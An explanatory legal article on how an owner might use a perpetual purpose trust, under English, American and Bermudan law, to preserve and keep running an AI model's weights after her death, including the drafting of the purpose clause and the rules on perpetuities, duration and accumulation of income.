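# Using a perpetual purpose trust to keep an AI model or other software running

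## What a purpose trust is and why courts used to refuse it

A purpose trust is a legal arrangement in which one person holds money or other property to carry out a stated purpose rather than for somebody's benefit. Charities can take this form too, but lawyers normally use the name only for non-charitable purposes, such as looking after a pet or holding a company's shares so that nobody can sell the company. For most of the last two centuries, English and American courts would not enforce these trusts. Legislatures in some places have since made them enforceable, and a few let them continue indefinitely, hence the name "perpetual purpose trust".

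The same device might serve someone who wants a particular AI model to keep running after their death. Suppose a woman has built a model, or has spent years talking to one whose files she owns, and wants it to still be running in a century. A trained model is stored in files as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for any input. To produce output, a computer has to load the weights and perform an enormous number of calculations. This step, called inference, needs suitable hardware and a steady supply of electricity. Keeping a model running therefore means preserving the weights and paying bills for as long as it runs. The law treats the model as property, like the server it runs on, and property cannot own a bank account. Somebody else has to hold the money, and the difficulty is how to bind that person once the owner is dead.

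### Gifts, requests and trusts

If a will left money to the model itself, the gift would fail, because a recipient must be able to own property. The money would go to whoever inherits the rest of the estate.

She could leave the money to a friend and ask the friend to keep the model running, but the friend would own the money outright and could spend it on something else. Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, an article on how writers might control their papers after death, describes a similar case. A diary is left to someone with instructions to show it only to close family, and the new owner might simply disregard them. Attaching conditions to the thing itself works little better. Simmons imagines the owner of a restored 1963 Ford Thunderbird who wants to forbid every later owner from modifying it. The first recipient can promise by contract not to modify the car, but later owners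 never made that promise, and courts dislike restrictions that bind each new owner of a piece of property. An owner who wants her model left unaltered has much the same problem.

The usual answer to a worry of this kind is a trust, which has three parties. The settlor puts property into the trust and sets its terms. The trustee, a person or company, legally owns the property but must use it as the terms direct. The beneficiary is the person for whom the trustee holds it. According to Simmons, an ordinary trust requires a settlor who intends to create it, some property, and a beneficiary whom a court can identify. The beneficiary can sue if the trustee steals the money, wastes it or does nothing. The settlor usually cannot sue, even while alive, unless the terms reserve that right.

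That dependence on the beneficiary goes back to how trusts began. In medieval England, landowners transferred land to others on the understanding that they would hold it for a third person, and some recipients kept it for themselves. The common law courts regarded these recipients as full owners, but the courts of equity, a separate set of courts that dealt with matters of conscience, ordered them to honour the understanding. In each case, somebody with a grievance had come to court and asked for the order.

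A trust to run a model has no beneficiary. The settlor could name a friend as beneficiary, but the friend would then have rights to benefit personally and may not care about the model at all. In England, an adult who is the only beneficiary can demand the whole fund and ignore the settlor's purpose.

### The beneficiary principle

Under the common-law beneficiary principle, a private trust fails unless an identifiable beneficiary can enforce it. The classic source is *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, decided by the High Court of Chancery in 1804 and affirmed on appeal in 1805. Ann Cracherode had left the residue of her personal estate, about £30,000, to the Bishop of Durham to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her next of kin sued, and their counsel argued that nobody could say what "liberality" meant, since the word had once covered combats between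 gladiators and wild beasts. The bishop claimed nothing for himself, so he had to be a trustee, and the only dispute was over who he held the money for.

Sir William Grant decided for the family. Except for charitable trusts, he held, "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." Lord Eldon agreed on appeal, reasoning that a court must be able to review what a trustee has done, correct it, and carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies.

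The decision in *Morice* combines two objections. The first is vagueness, which a trust for a model could largely avoid because a settlor can identify a set of weights exactly. The second is that nobody can sue to enforce the trust, and careful wording cannot fix that. Viscount Simonds made the second objection on its own in *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales*, a 1959 Privy Council appeal, observing that "a purpose or object cannot sue".

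In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), the court applied both objections to a much more ambitious plan. Waldorf Astor, who owned the *Observer* newspaper, had set up a trust whose purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held that these purposes failed. Given the history of equity, he found it hard to picture obligations that nobody could enforce, and he was uneasy about large funds, devoted to private purposes, that no court or government department could control or reform. The second concern would apply with some force to a well-funded trust that paid for computing with no end date.

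According to The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952), the case was a "purely friendly action" to settle the trust's validity while its principal founder was still alive. The provisions on the trustees' powers and the trust's continuity survived. The provision on the use of the profits failed, but the magazine thought it would be easy to repair. A founder who learns of a defect in time can redraft the trust, but once the founder has died, the heirs will generally have more to gain from leaving the defect alone.

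In *Re Endacott, decd.; Corpe v Endacott* (1959), Albert Endacott had left his residuary estate to his parish council "for the purpose of providing some useful memorial to myself". The council first argued that these words merely explained his motive, so it could take the money free of any duty. The Court of Appeal held that they imposed an obligation. Such an obligation needed either a beneficiary or a recognised exception, and the memorial had neither, so the gift failed and the money passed as if he had made no will. A model's owner would face the same problem when drafting a will. The friend she leaves money to has no duty to keep the model running if she only requests it, but if she makes it binding, the trust is void and her relatives take the fund.

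### Why running one model is not normally a charity

Charitable trusts have been exempt from the beneficiary principle for centuries. A charitable trust serves a purpose that benefits the public, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, religion or health. A public official, usually the attorney general, enforces it. Gary writes in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* that because the public benefits, there is both a reason for the state to enforce the trust and someone to do so.

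Kindness alone does not make a purpose charitable. Gary gives the example of a gift that provides every child in a school with a small sum to buy sweets on the last day of term. The children would enjoy it, but it neither relieves poverty nor educates anyone, so it is merely benevolent. Maintaining one private model is even less charitable. If the money only keeps running a model that its late owner was fond of, the public gets nothing from it, and an attorney general has no reason to get involved.

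A public archive of software could preserve the weights and documentation of many models and let students and researchers run them. Such an archive would resemble a museum or library, and a court might well accept its purpose as educational and therefore charitable. As a charitable trust, it would have a public enforcer and be exempt from the usual limits on duration, and its collection could include the settlor's own model.

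This would give her less control. The trustees would owe their duty to public education, and if nobody wanted to study her model, they might reasonably keep its files and stop paying for inference. A court could also use cy pres, its power to redirect a charitable trust to the nearest workable purpose when the original one fails. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, that power extends to purposes that have become wasteful. It is also unsafe to write one fund for both aims. In *Morice*, counsel for the family argued that if part of a gift could go to something other than charity, the whole gift must fail. In *Endacott*, the trial judge thought the words too wide because they might include non-charitable purposes.

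### Graves, animals and a sports ground

Courts did tolerate a few private purposes, mostly the care of graves and monuments, the saying of masses for the dead, and the care of animals. Lawyers call these honorary trusts because performance depends on the trustee's honour. As Gary describes the American version, a willing trustee may spend the money as the settlor asked, but has no duty to. If the trustee declines or doesn't act within a reasonable time, the people entitled to the rest of the estate can petition the court and take the property.

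So the only people with a right to go to court are those who profit when the purpose fails. This matters a great deal when the trust has to pay a computing bill every month for decades. It may not matter much when the trust is for a dog, which will live only a few more years with a trustee who probably already knew it.

It is also doubtful that a trust for a model would qualify even for this treatment. In *Endacott* the council asked the Court of Appeal to treat the memorial as another of these "anomalous" cases, and Lord Evershed refused to go "appreciably beyond" the existing decisions. American law is looser. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, extends the treatment to specific private purposes generally, provided they are not capricious. A purpose qualifies if it meets a desire that many people have, even if most do not, and if the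 sum is not unreasonably large. Among the purposes that courts rejected, Gary lists destroying a house, publishing worthless writings and exhibiting worthless art. Many people might sympathise with a wish to keep a model running. The size of the fund is the more likely obstacle, since running a model forever would probably cost far more than a headstone.

The Restatement also suggests that an honorary trust should normally end within 21 years. It makes exceptions for an animal's lifetime and for the care of a grave while the settlor's spouse and children are alive. One reason is that these purposes tie up so little money, which would not apply to a trust for running an AI model.

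In *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969), an English court also upheld a trust whose terms described a purpose. A Cheltenham company had transferred land to trustees in 1936 as a sports ground, primarily for its employees. Mr Justice Goff thought the beneficiary principle was aimed at abstract or impersonal purposes, and that the employees had a direct enough interest to go to court. On this approach, a settlor might direct trustees to run a model for her children or the members of a club to use, and they could sue if the service stopped.

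The reach of *Denley* is uncertain. According to *Purpose trusts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Appleby, the preferred view in England is that a trust needs both people who can sue and identifiable people who would take the property if the purpose failed. Canadian courts have been more generous. But even a generous reading protects the model only as something people use. If the users lose interest or prefer a newer model, nobody has a reason to complain when the trustees switch the old one off.

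### The Uniform Trust Code and its 21 years

American reformers dealt with the enforcement problem by statute. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed the Uniform Trust Code in 2000, and two of its sections make the old honorary trusts enforceable. Section 408 lets a settlor create a trust for animals alive during the settlor's lifetime, which lasts until the last of them dies. Section 409 covers other non-charitable purposes, so a trust for an AI model would need to rely on it. Under both sections, the settlor can appoint a person to enforce the trust, and the court can appoint one if the settlor has not. This largely answers the objection in *Morice*, because there is now somebody in whose favour a court can order performance.

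But the drafters had graves and small bequests in mind, and they kept a time limit. Section 409 trusts "may not be enforced for more than [21] years", with the number in brackets so that each state could choose its own. The Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* and the Vermont General Assembly's section of the same name, current to the 2026 session, both keep the 21-year limit. Neither says whether a willing trustee could carry on unsupervised after that. The Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* explicitly provides that the trust then terminates and the trustee must distribute whatever is left, first as the trust instrument directs and otherwise to the settlor or the settlor's successors.

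Twenty-one years is too short for a model. A trust that began in 2030 could not be enforced after 2051, though the weights would be as usable as on the first day if someone had looked after the copies. The limit also makes it risky to put in enough money for a longer run. Under section 409, a court can release any property beyond what the purpose requires, and unless the terms provide otherwise, the excess goes back to the settlor or the settlor's successors. A fund large enough to pay for inference indefinitely would look like a large surplus compared with 21 years of bills, and the heirs could ask the court to release it before the 21 years ended.

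The founders of Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, faced similar restrictions when they wanted a trust to own their business permanently. Oregon lets purpose trusts last 90 years instead of 21, but the company's lawyers still judged the state's statute a poor fit. Gary recounts that they used Delaware law instead because Delaware's legislature had removed the restrictions, and that the company signed its trust agreement with a Delaware trustee in April 2018. Bermuda has also removed such restrictions, and Appleby notes that a purpose trust there may last indefinitely.

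## Choosing the property and wording the purpose

A perpetual purpose trust needs property that will last and a purpose the trustee can carry out. The settlor has a wide choice of property. The South Dakota Legislature's *Trusts for noncharitable purposes*, for example, allows a purpose trust to hold property of any kind, including the thing it exists to look after, so one trustee can own both the model and the money to keep it running.

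### What the trustee can hold

The best property for the trust is a complete copy of an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The trustee can keep the files on its own disks, where no company can switch the model off. Besides the weights, the trustee needs the file that splits text into units the model can process, a description of the model's structure, software to run the model, and any standing instructions that shaped how it spoke to the settlor.

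The trustee needs permission to use the model's files as well as a copy of them. Some developers release models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone who receives a copy a permanent right to use it. Meta's licences for its Llama models are non-transferable, and Meta can terminate them if the user breaks the terms. A settlor with a licence like that may be unable to pass her permission to the trustee. It is safer for the trustee itself to download the model and accept the licence while the developer still offers it.

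A settlor who built or modified the model can assign her rights in it to the trustee. These might include copyright in the code and training material, and trade secrets. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, so the assignment should cover every right she has without depending on any one of them. If an employer or a collaborator owns part of the work, the trustee gets only her share.

The trustee could also own a server, but hardware wears out, so the terms should let the trustee sell and replace it. Alternatively, the trustee could rent computers under a hosting contract and load its own files onto them. If the hosting provider closes, another can run the same files.

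For someone who has talked to a model for years, the saved conversations may matter more than the weights, because without them the model would respond to her family as it would to strangers. The conversations are ordinary files, and she should export them regularly. A domain name, the web address where people reach the model, is much harder to keep. The owner can register most names for no more than ten years at a time and loses the name if she misses a renewal, so the trust's purpose should not depend on keeping a particular address.

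### Why a hosted account is the weak case

Many people who are attached to a model don't have its files. They use it through an account with a company that runs the model on its own computers and decides how long to keep it available. In *Model deprecations*, its published schedule for Claude models, the AI company Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. After retirement, requests to the model fail. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4 on 14 April 2026 and carried it out on 15 June, about thirteen months after the date in the model's identifier. A trustee could not have prevented this, however much money the trust held. Governments can also intervene. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that the US government pulled another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in June 2026,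 though Anthropic now lists it as active.

The provider may also fail. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract offered the assets "as-is" and left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted for users' data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November and that Character.AI chose it as an opening bidder the next day. Character.AI tried to keep the backer's name secret, but named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, after the judge made disclosure a condition. The article also reports that 42 attorneys general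 objected to the sale, saying the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It would receive the brand, website, apps and AI models. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

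If the sale closes on those terms, the service will have survived its owner's bankruptcy because somebody wanted to buy it. An account holder has no say in what the buyer does next, and the buyer could replace the model behind a character while keeping the character's name and picture. A trustee who had paid for years of service in advance would have little more protection, because an American company in bankruptcy can generally reject a contract and leave the customer with a claim for damages, which may be worth very little.

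Disney's deal in the same auction is closer to what a trustee would want. Disney is to pay $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. Such a licence does not depend on the seller staying in business. American bankruptcy law also lets licensees of most kinds of intellectual property keep using it if the owner goes bankrupt and rejects the licence. That is of little use without the files, so a trustee who buys a licence to a closed model should insist on receiving a copy, or that an independent agent hold one to release if the company fails. A leading AI company would probably refuse, since its weights are among its most valuable secrets.

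### A company's promise to keep the weights

The owner of a closed model might look after it without a trust. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment in a newsletter post, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, and said it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

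Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have, restates the commitment but makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. A purpose trust would be one way to do that, if the company transferred copies to the trustee before its creditors could claim them.

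The commitment covers storage, and most retired models are not available to use. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to software developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not commit to doing this for every future model, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with the number served.

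The settlor may reasonably take some comfort from Anthropic's promise, but it gives her no property to put in a trust. The company can revise its policy, and her trustee would have no obvious right to demand a copy of the model or to make the company run one.

### Storing, keeping runnable and answering

"Keep my model alive" could mean at least three things. The trustee might only store the files and check that they have not decayed. It might also keep them runnable, which means maintaining suitable software and proving from time to time that the model still works. Or it might offer inference continuously, so that anyone with permission can use the model at any time. Storage is by far the cheapest option, and continuous inference is the most expensive.

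The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which revised the state's purpose trust statute in August 2025, makes a trust valid if it has a "declared purpose that is not impossible of attainment". Storing a model's files easily meets this test. Keeping them runnable should meet it too, since inference is ordinary arithmetic on a very large scale. If today's chips disappear, a programmer with a full description of the model could write new software to run it on newer ones.

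Continuous inference needs more careful wording. No computer service runs without interruption, so an heir could argue that a trust to run the model "continuously and forever" is impossible to carry out. From the first day, though, a trustee could meet a duty to keep the model available as far as the fund and available technology reasonably allow. The Delaware statute also confines trust property to its intended use, so the declared purpose should mention less obvious expenses, such as security work, replacement hardware and technical advice. Otherwise the trustee may hesitate to pay for them.

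South Dakota's list of permitted activities suits software well. *Trust for care of animal, care of other property*, a section of the state's code, validates trusts for the care of "any other property", and the activities it lists include maintenance, upkeep, continuation and preservation. Storing the files is preservation, and keeping them runnable is maintenance or upkeep. Inference is harder to classify, because using a thing is different from looking after it, but "continuation" is a natural word for keeping a service going. The section also covers any other lawful non-charitable purpose, so it should matter little whether inference counts as continuation.

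The purpose must be lawful. A trust to run stolen weights would fail in South Dakota, and a model that is legal today might become illegal to operate later. Stating the three jobs separately helps keep a ban on running the model from also ending the trustee's duty to store it. If the purpose becomes impossible or unlawful altogether, a South Dakota court must redirect the trust to a purpose as close as possible to what the settlor intended.

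### How certain the purpose must be

A trustee also has to know what the purpose means. Bermuda's Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989, as amended in 1998, requires purposes to be "sufficiently certain to allow the trust to be carried out". The Supreme Court of Bermuda was the first court to interpret those words, in *Wong v Grand View Private Trust Company Limited* (2022).

The case concerned the fortune of Y.C. and Y.T. Wang, the brothers who built Formosa Plastics in Taiwan. Five Bermuda purpose trusts held assets worth at least $14 billion. Their purposes included holding shares in the group, keeping its companies competitive, helping "mankind" and accomplishing "the Founders' Vision", a long statement of the brothers' beliefs about business and society. The brothers' descendants could not benefit from the trusts. Y.C.'s eldest son, Winston Wong, and his cousin Tony Wang sued to recover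 the assets for the heirs.

Wong's counsel argued that a trustee must always be able to tell whether a particular use of the money falls within the purpose. Counsel asked whether a trust to improve living standards and solve social problems "from their root" would cover a war against the Taliban or a campaign against Texas's abortion law. Assistant Justice Kawaley replied that sensible trustees would never consider such projects. He accepted that the trustee and the court should first ask whether a proposed action is within the purposes, but added that if they cannot tell, the trust still stands unless the uncertainty makes it impossible to carry out the trust as a whole. He also held that a court should read the document in favour of validity where it can.

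He distinguished doubt about what a purpose allows from doubt about which allowed course is best. The trustees might disagree about how to keep a plastics company competitive, but that is a business judgment and does not make the purpose uncertain. He thought "The Founders' Vision" would probably have been too uncertain as the only purpose, but he accepted it as a guide to the other purposes, which were clear.

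A trust for a model should meet this test more easily than a trust for mankind. "Store the files listed in the schedule" leaves almost no doubt about what the trustee must do. Sentimental wording is the danger. If the only purpose is to "preserve the spirit of our conversations", the trustee cannot tell whether a newer model that imitates the old one would satisfy it. The same words would be useful as guidance beside a precise list of files.

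The judge also held that one Bermuda trust can combine charitable and non-charitable purposes. A settlor there could therefore use a single trust to fund both her own model and a public software archive. At common law, the old case of *Morice* put such a mixed trust at risk of being invalid.

Baker McKenzie's *Wong v. Grand view & others* (2022), an article by the firm that represented Winston Wong, criticises the certainty test as a low bar with little support in the statute. The firm was on the losing side, but its objection to the second stage has some merit, because it is odd to uphold a trust when nobody can say what part of it means. A settlor can avoid the argument by drafting every purpose to pass the first stage. The judge upheld most of the trusts but set aside the transfer of Y.C.'s half of the assets in the fifth. The firm reported that appeals had been filed. The ruling is a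 first-instance decision and does not bind courts in Delaware or South Dakota.

A separate dispute in the same family did reach the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal. *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* concerned the Global Resource Trust, an ordinary trust for the brothers' descendants. Its trustee had power to add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons", and used it to remove the whole family and transfer everything to one of the purpose trusts. The family members won, according to *Privy Council provides clarity on proper scope of trustee powers*, an account by Tony Wang's solicitors, Stewarts. Under the ruling, a trustee must use even a very broad power for the purpose for which the settlor granted it, so a power to "update" an AI model would not necessarily let the trustee replace it.

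### Would a court stop a trust from running an unused model?

A court may refuse to enforce a purpose it considers pointless, even if the purpose is possible, lawful and clear. In *Brown v Burdett*, an English case of 1882, a woman had told her trustees to block up nearly all the rooms of her house for twenty years. The court refused to enforce the instruction and treated the house as property her will had not disposed of for that period.

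Two Scottish cases about the M'Caig family of Oban went further. John Stuart M'Caig, a banker, left his estate to put up towers and statues of himself and his relatives. His sister Catherine challenged the will, and in 1907 the Court of Session held the scheme invalid. One judge, Lord Kyllachy, thought that permanently devoting a large estate's income to objects of no use to anybody ought to be unlawful, if it was not already. Catherine then left instructions in her own will for bronze statues of the family. In 1915 the court struck down those instructions too, as a waste of money contrary to public policy.

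An heir who wanted the fund could argue that a server nobody uses is like the M'Caig statues, benefiting no one, and that it also spends money on electricity. The objection is weaker if the trust only stores the model. Blocking up a house prevents any family from living in it, but storing a copy of an open-weight model costs little and deprives nobody of anything. The objection is stronger if the trust holds the only copy of a valuable model and forbids everyone to use it.

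For inference, how easily the purpose can be defended depends largely on what "running" means. A language model calculates only when it receives input. Without users, it either sits idle on expensive chips or processes text supplied by a program, producing output no one will read. Generating unread output would be the hardest to defend, particularly with a large fund. Keeping the model ready to load on request has an identifiable use, even if years pass between requests, and needs no dedicated chips in the meantime.

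The statutes give the trustee a stronger argument than the M'Caigs had. Delaware's requires the purpose to be possible and South Dakota's requires it to be lawful, but neither requires it to be useful. An heir would have to argue that a general rule of public policy still applies alongside the statutes. This would be easier in Bermuda, whose Act expressly excludes purposes that are contrary to public policy. Courts in all three places would probably uphold a trust to store a model and run it on request, but a large fund to keep a model talking to itself would be at real risk.

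### A sample clause

The purpose also has to identify the model after decades of technical change. A lawyer might start from wording like this:

> 1. The Model is the set of files listed in Schedule 1 (the Original Files), each identified by its SHA-256 fingerprint.
> 2. The Trustee shall keep at least three complete, unaltered copies of the Original Files in at least two countries, and shall check every fingerprint once a year.
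> 3. The Trustee shall keep the Model capable of running, and shall run it at least once a year to confirm this.
> 4. So far as the fund and available technology reasonably allow, the Trustee shall let the persons described in Schedule 2 use the Model within seven days of a request.
> 5. A running copy counts as the Model if (a) the Trustee made it from the Original Files by changing only the file format, numerical precision, software or hardware, and (b) in the tests in Schedule 3, its most probable next word matches the recorded answer at least 98% of the time.
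> 6. The Trustee may repair the surrounding software, filter the Model's input and output, and restrict its connections, where security or the law requires. A copy with weights altered by further training is not the Model. The Trustee may run such a copy only if the law forbids running the Model.
> 7. If the Trustee cannot perform all of these duties, paragraph 2 takes priority over paragraph 3, and paragraph 3 over paragraph 4.
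> 8. If it is unclear whether a copy counts as the Model, the Enforcer shall decide after taking independent technical advice.

A SHA-256 fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit of the file almost certainly changes the code, so the fingerprint is excellent for checking stored copies. It is useless for running copies because engineers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the files to about a quarter of their size, but it changes every fingerprint and some of the output. Moving to new chips can also alter the output, even when the weights stay the same, because different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Paragraph 5 therefore sets tests for behaviour as well as origin.

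The figure of 98% is fairly loose. If each word in a 500-word reply independently has a 98% chance of matching, the chance that the whole reply matches is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 24,000. At 99.9% per word it rises to about 61%, but a threshold that high might rule out the compression that makes the model affordable. No number is obviously right, so the settlor should choose one after trying compressed copies herself. The tests should include long conversations of the kind she cares about, and someone has to record the reference answers while the original setup still works.

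A settlor is most likely to regret paragraph 6. It freezes the model's knowledge at the date of the files, and her grandchildren might prefer a version trained on events since 2030. She could permit further training, but then the model might drift. Twenty small updates could each pass a comparison with the previous version and together produce a model she would not recognise. If she allows training, each new version should undergo the original tests, and the trustee should keep the Original Files regardless.

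Paragraph 8 settles disputes cheaply, and *Wong* offers some support for it. In that case, the judge upheld a purpose that let the trustee decide, in its "sole discretion", which charities fitted the Founders' Vision. But an enforcer who approved an entirely different model because it was cheaper to run would be using the power for the wrong reason, and a court could set the decision aside if someone with the right to challenge it did so.

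## The time limits on trusts and how statutes remove them

The sample clause gives the trustee duties but no end date. At common law, the missing end date alone would make the trust void, even if the settlor had described the model precisely. The rule against perpetuities limits how long the future ownership of property may stay uncertain. The duration rule limits how long a purpose trust may tie property up, and the accumulation rule limits how long a trustee may save income instead of spending it. Lawyers often call all three rules "perpetuities", so a settlor can easily choose, by mistake, a state that has abolished one rule but kept another.

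One clause can be used to test all of them. Suppose a settlor dies in 2030, having directed the trustee in her will: "Run the Model. When it can no longer be run, pay what is left to the then oldest grandchild of X." In 2030, X is alive and has one daughter but no grandchildren.

### The rule against perpetuities

A future interest vests when its owner is known and no condition remains except the passage of time. Under the common-law rule, the interest is void unless it is certain from the start to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive at its creation. English judges took about 150 years to settle on that period. According to Dukeminier and Krier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (2003), the judges thought a father could sensibly control family land during the lives of relatives he knew and then until the next generation grew up, but would be guessing beyond that.

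In the example, nobody can identify who will take the money until the model stops running. Suppose X's daughter has a son in 2035, X and the daughter are both dead by 2080, and the model runs until 2115. The son would become entitled at age 80, 35 years after the last relevant death, which is 14 years too late. At common law this possibility makes the gift void in 2030, even if the model breaks down in 2031. The gift would be valid if X and all of X's children had died before the settlor, because every grandchild who could collect would already be alive and could collect only during his or her own lifetime.

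The rule invalidates only the gift of the leftover money, which would then go to the settlor's successors. It does not stop the trustee from running the model.

The simplest solution is to name the final recipient when creating the trust. In *Renner's Estate*, a Pennsylvania case that Simmons discusses, a woman left most of her estate in trust to maintain her pets and, after the last one died, to Mary Riesing. Riesing's right vested as soon as the trust began, although she might wait decades for the money. The settlor in our example could likewise leave the remainder to a named friend "or her estate". That gift would be valid even if the friend's successors had to wait three centuries to receive it. A gift to the model itself, to take effect if the law ever allows it to own property, would be contingent, so the rule would apply in full.

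Many American states have softened the rule. In 1947, Pennsylvania began judging gifts by what happened rather than what might have happened. The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities, a model law from the 1980s, allows 90 years for an interest to vest, after which a court can rewrite the gift. Under that law the grandson could collect in 2115, because the deadline would be 2120.

### The duration rule

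Naming a friend does not address the other half of the clause. The friend's interest would vest on the first day, but the trustee might run the model for 500 years, and the property would be tied up all that time. The duration rule is meant to prevent this. Simmons describes it as a "shadowy" counterpart to the rule against perpetuities, because courts applied it to purpose trusts without giving it a settled name. Under this rule, a purpose trust is void if the trustee's work could continue for more than 21 years after the death of the last person whose life limits the trust.

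Only human lives can be used to measure a trust's time limit, and a model has no natural lifespan. A trust to keep a model running "until it can no longer be run" therefore has no time limit and fails from the beginning.

The settlor could add an end date. George Bernard Shaw's will used a period ending 20 years after the death of the last descendant of King George V who was alive when Shaw died. Simmons estimates that such a clause can keep a trust going for about ninety years. If our settlor ended her trust at the end of such a period or when the model stopped, whichever came first, the purpose would satisfy the duration rule. The gift to the oldest grandchild would also be valid, since the recipient would be known by the deadline.

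The Court of Appeals of Ohio found another way to put a limit on a trust in *In re Searight's Estate* (1950). George Searight had left his dog, Trixie, to Florence Hand. He also left $1,000 in a savings account, from which his executor was to pay her 75 cents a day for the dog's keep "as long as it shall live". Anything left at Trixie's death would go to whichever of five named people were still living. The state tax department wanted inheritance tax on the money and argued that the gift for the dog was invalid.

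The court divided $1,000 by 75 cents a day and found that the money would last three years and 238⅓ days. With interest at 6%, which the court considered high, it would last four years and 57½ days. The gift was therefore valid, because the amounts Searight chose limited how long it could last even though he stated no time limit.

Simmons calls this reasoning "neat but wrong", because the common law requires certainty and the court relied on a likely rate of interest. The daily payments came to $273.75 a year, so an account that paid a little over 27% interest would never have run out. No savings bank would have paid that much, but under the old rules even absurd possibilities count. The criticism affects only the duration rule. The gifts to the five people satisfied the rule against perpetuities however long Trixie lived, because all five were alive when Searight died and each had to be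 alive to collect, so their gifts were certain to vest or fail within their lifetimes.

The same calculation could show that a small trust for a model complies with the rule. A fund of $200,000 that pays out a fixed $100 a day lasts 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, before interest. But a fund of $1 million lasts more than 27 years at that rate, and if it earns 4% a year, its income of $40,000 exceeds the annual cost of $36,500 and it never runs out. Under the Ohio court's method, the larger trust would break the rule. A settlor who puts in enough money for the model to run indefinitely cannot rely on *Searight* and needs a statute.

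### The accumulation rule

Suppose the fund earns $100,000 in a year, running the model costs $60,000, and the trustee saves the other $40,000 for new hardware. The accumulation rule applies to that $40,000, whether the final gift is to an unborn grandchild or to a friend named in the will.

*The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) traces the rule against accumulating income to the will of Peter Thellusson, a rich English merchant who died in 1797. Thellusson ordered his trustees to save all the income from most of his estate during the lives of nine male descendants, and then give the whole fund to his oldest male descendant. His family sued, but in 1805 the House of Lords upheld the will, holding that a settlor could order income to be saved for as long as the perpetuity period. By then Parliament had passed an Act restricting later settlors to shorter periods,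 because people feared that compound interest would create enormous fortunes. One forecast was that Thellusson's £600,000 would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million, but the trust held less than £1 million when it ended in 1856.

England has since repealed its restrictions for new private trusts, but a version of the rule still applies in parts of the United States. In *Gertman v Burdick* (1941), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia treated it as part of American common law, with the same time limit as the rule against perpetuities. At common law, the trustee in our example could save the $40,000 a year for that period but would then have to stop.

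How much this would hurt the trust depends on what counts as saving. Sitkoff quotes an American Law Institute definition that excludes income a trustee retains in the course of "judicious management". That exclusion probably covers money held for next year's servers, but probably not 40% of the income saved for two centuries to build a bigger fund.

Simmons warns that if a court decided that spending on a purpose was not a "distribution", it might treat the trustee as accumulating all of the trust's income. That seems unlikely for an electricity bill, because the money has left the trust. The answer is less clear when the trustee uses income to buy a server, because the trust then owns the server.

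### What South Dakota removed

South Dakota's section 55-1-20 abolishes the common-law rule against perpetuities, any rule restricting the accumulation of income, and any common-law rule limiting the duration of purpose trusts. Every part of the example is therefore valid there, so the trustee can run the model for 300 years, save income throughout, and then look for the oldest grandchild of X.

By that time, X's grandchildren will all have died, so the gift will be valid under the statute but there will be no one to receive it. A settlor who expects the trust to last should choose a recipient that might still exist, such as "X's oldest living descendant", and name a charity as an alternative in case X has no living descendants.

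Dukeminier and Krier note that when South Dakota gave up the rule against perpetuities, it adopted a limit on how long the power to sell property can be suspended. A family trust meets this requirement easily because its trustee can sell one investment and buy another. A trust that forbids the trustee ever to part with the model would be harder to fit within this limit. Simmons cites a 1947 Connecticut case, *Alexander v House*, in which a woman wanted her home maintained forever as a resting place for her own ashes and her daughter's. The court held that this was an invalid restraint on selling the house.

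A trust that holds software can avoid this problem in a way that a trust holding a house cannot, because the trustee can sell a copy and keep one. A cautious settlor would give the trustee power to sell anything in the trust, including any copyright in the model, so long as the trustee keeps a complete set of files and the right to run them.

### Delaware and the 110-year rule for land

Section 503(a) in the Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* prevents the rule against perpetuities and the duration rule from voiding an interest in land or other property held in trust. For personal property, which includes money, shares, servers and computer files, the section protects the interest from "any rule", which may include rules against restraints on selling. Section 506 validates any instruction to accumulate income.

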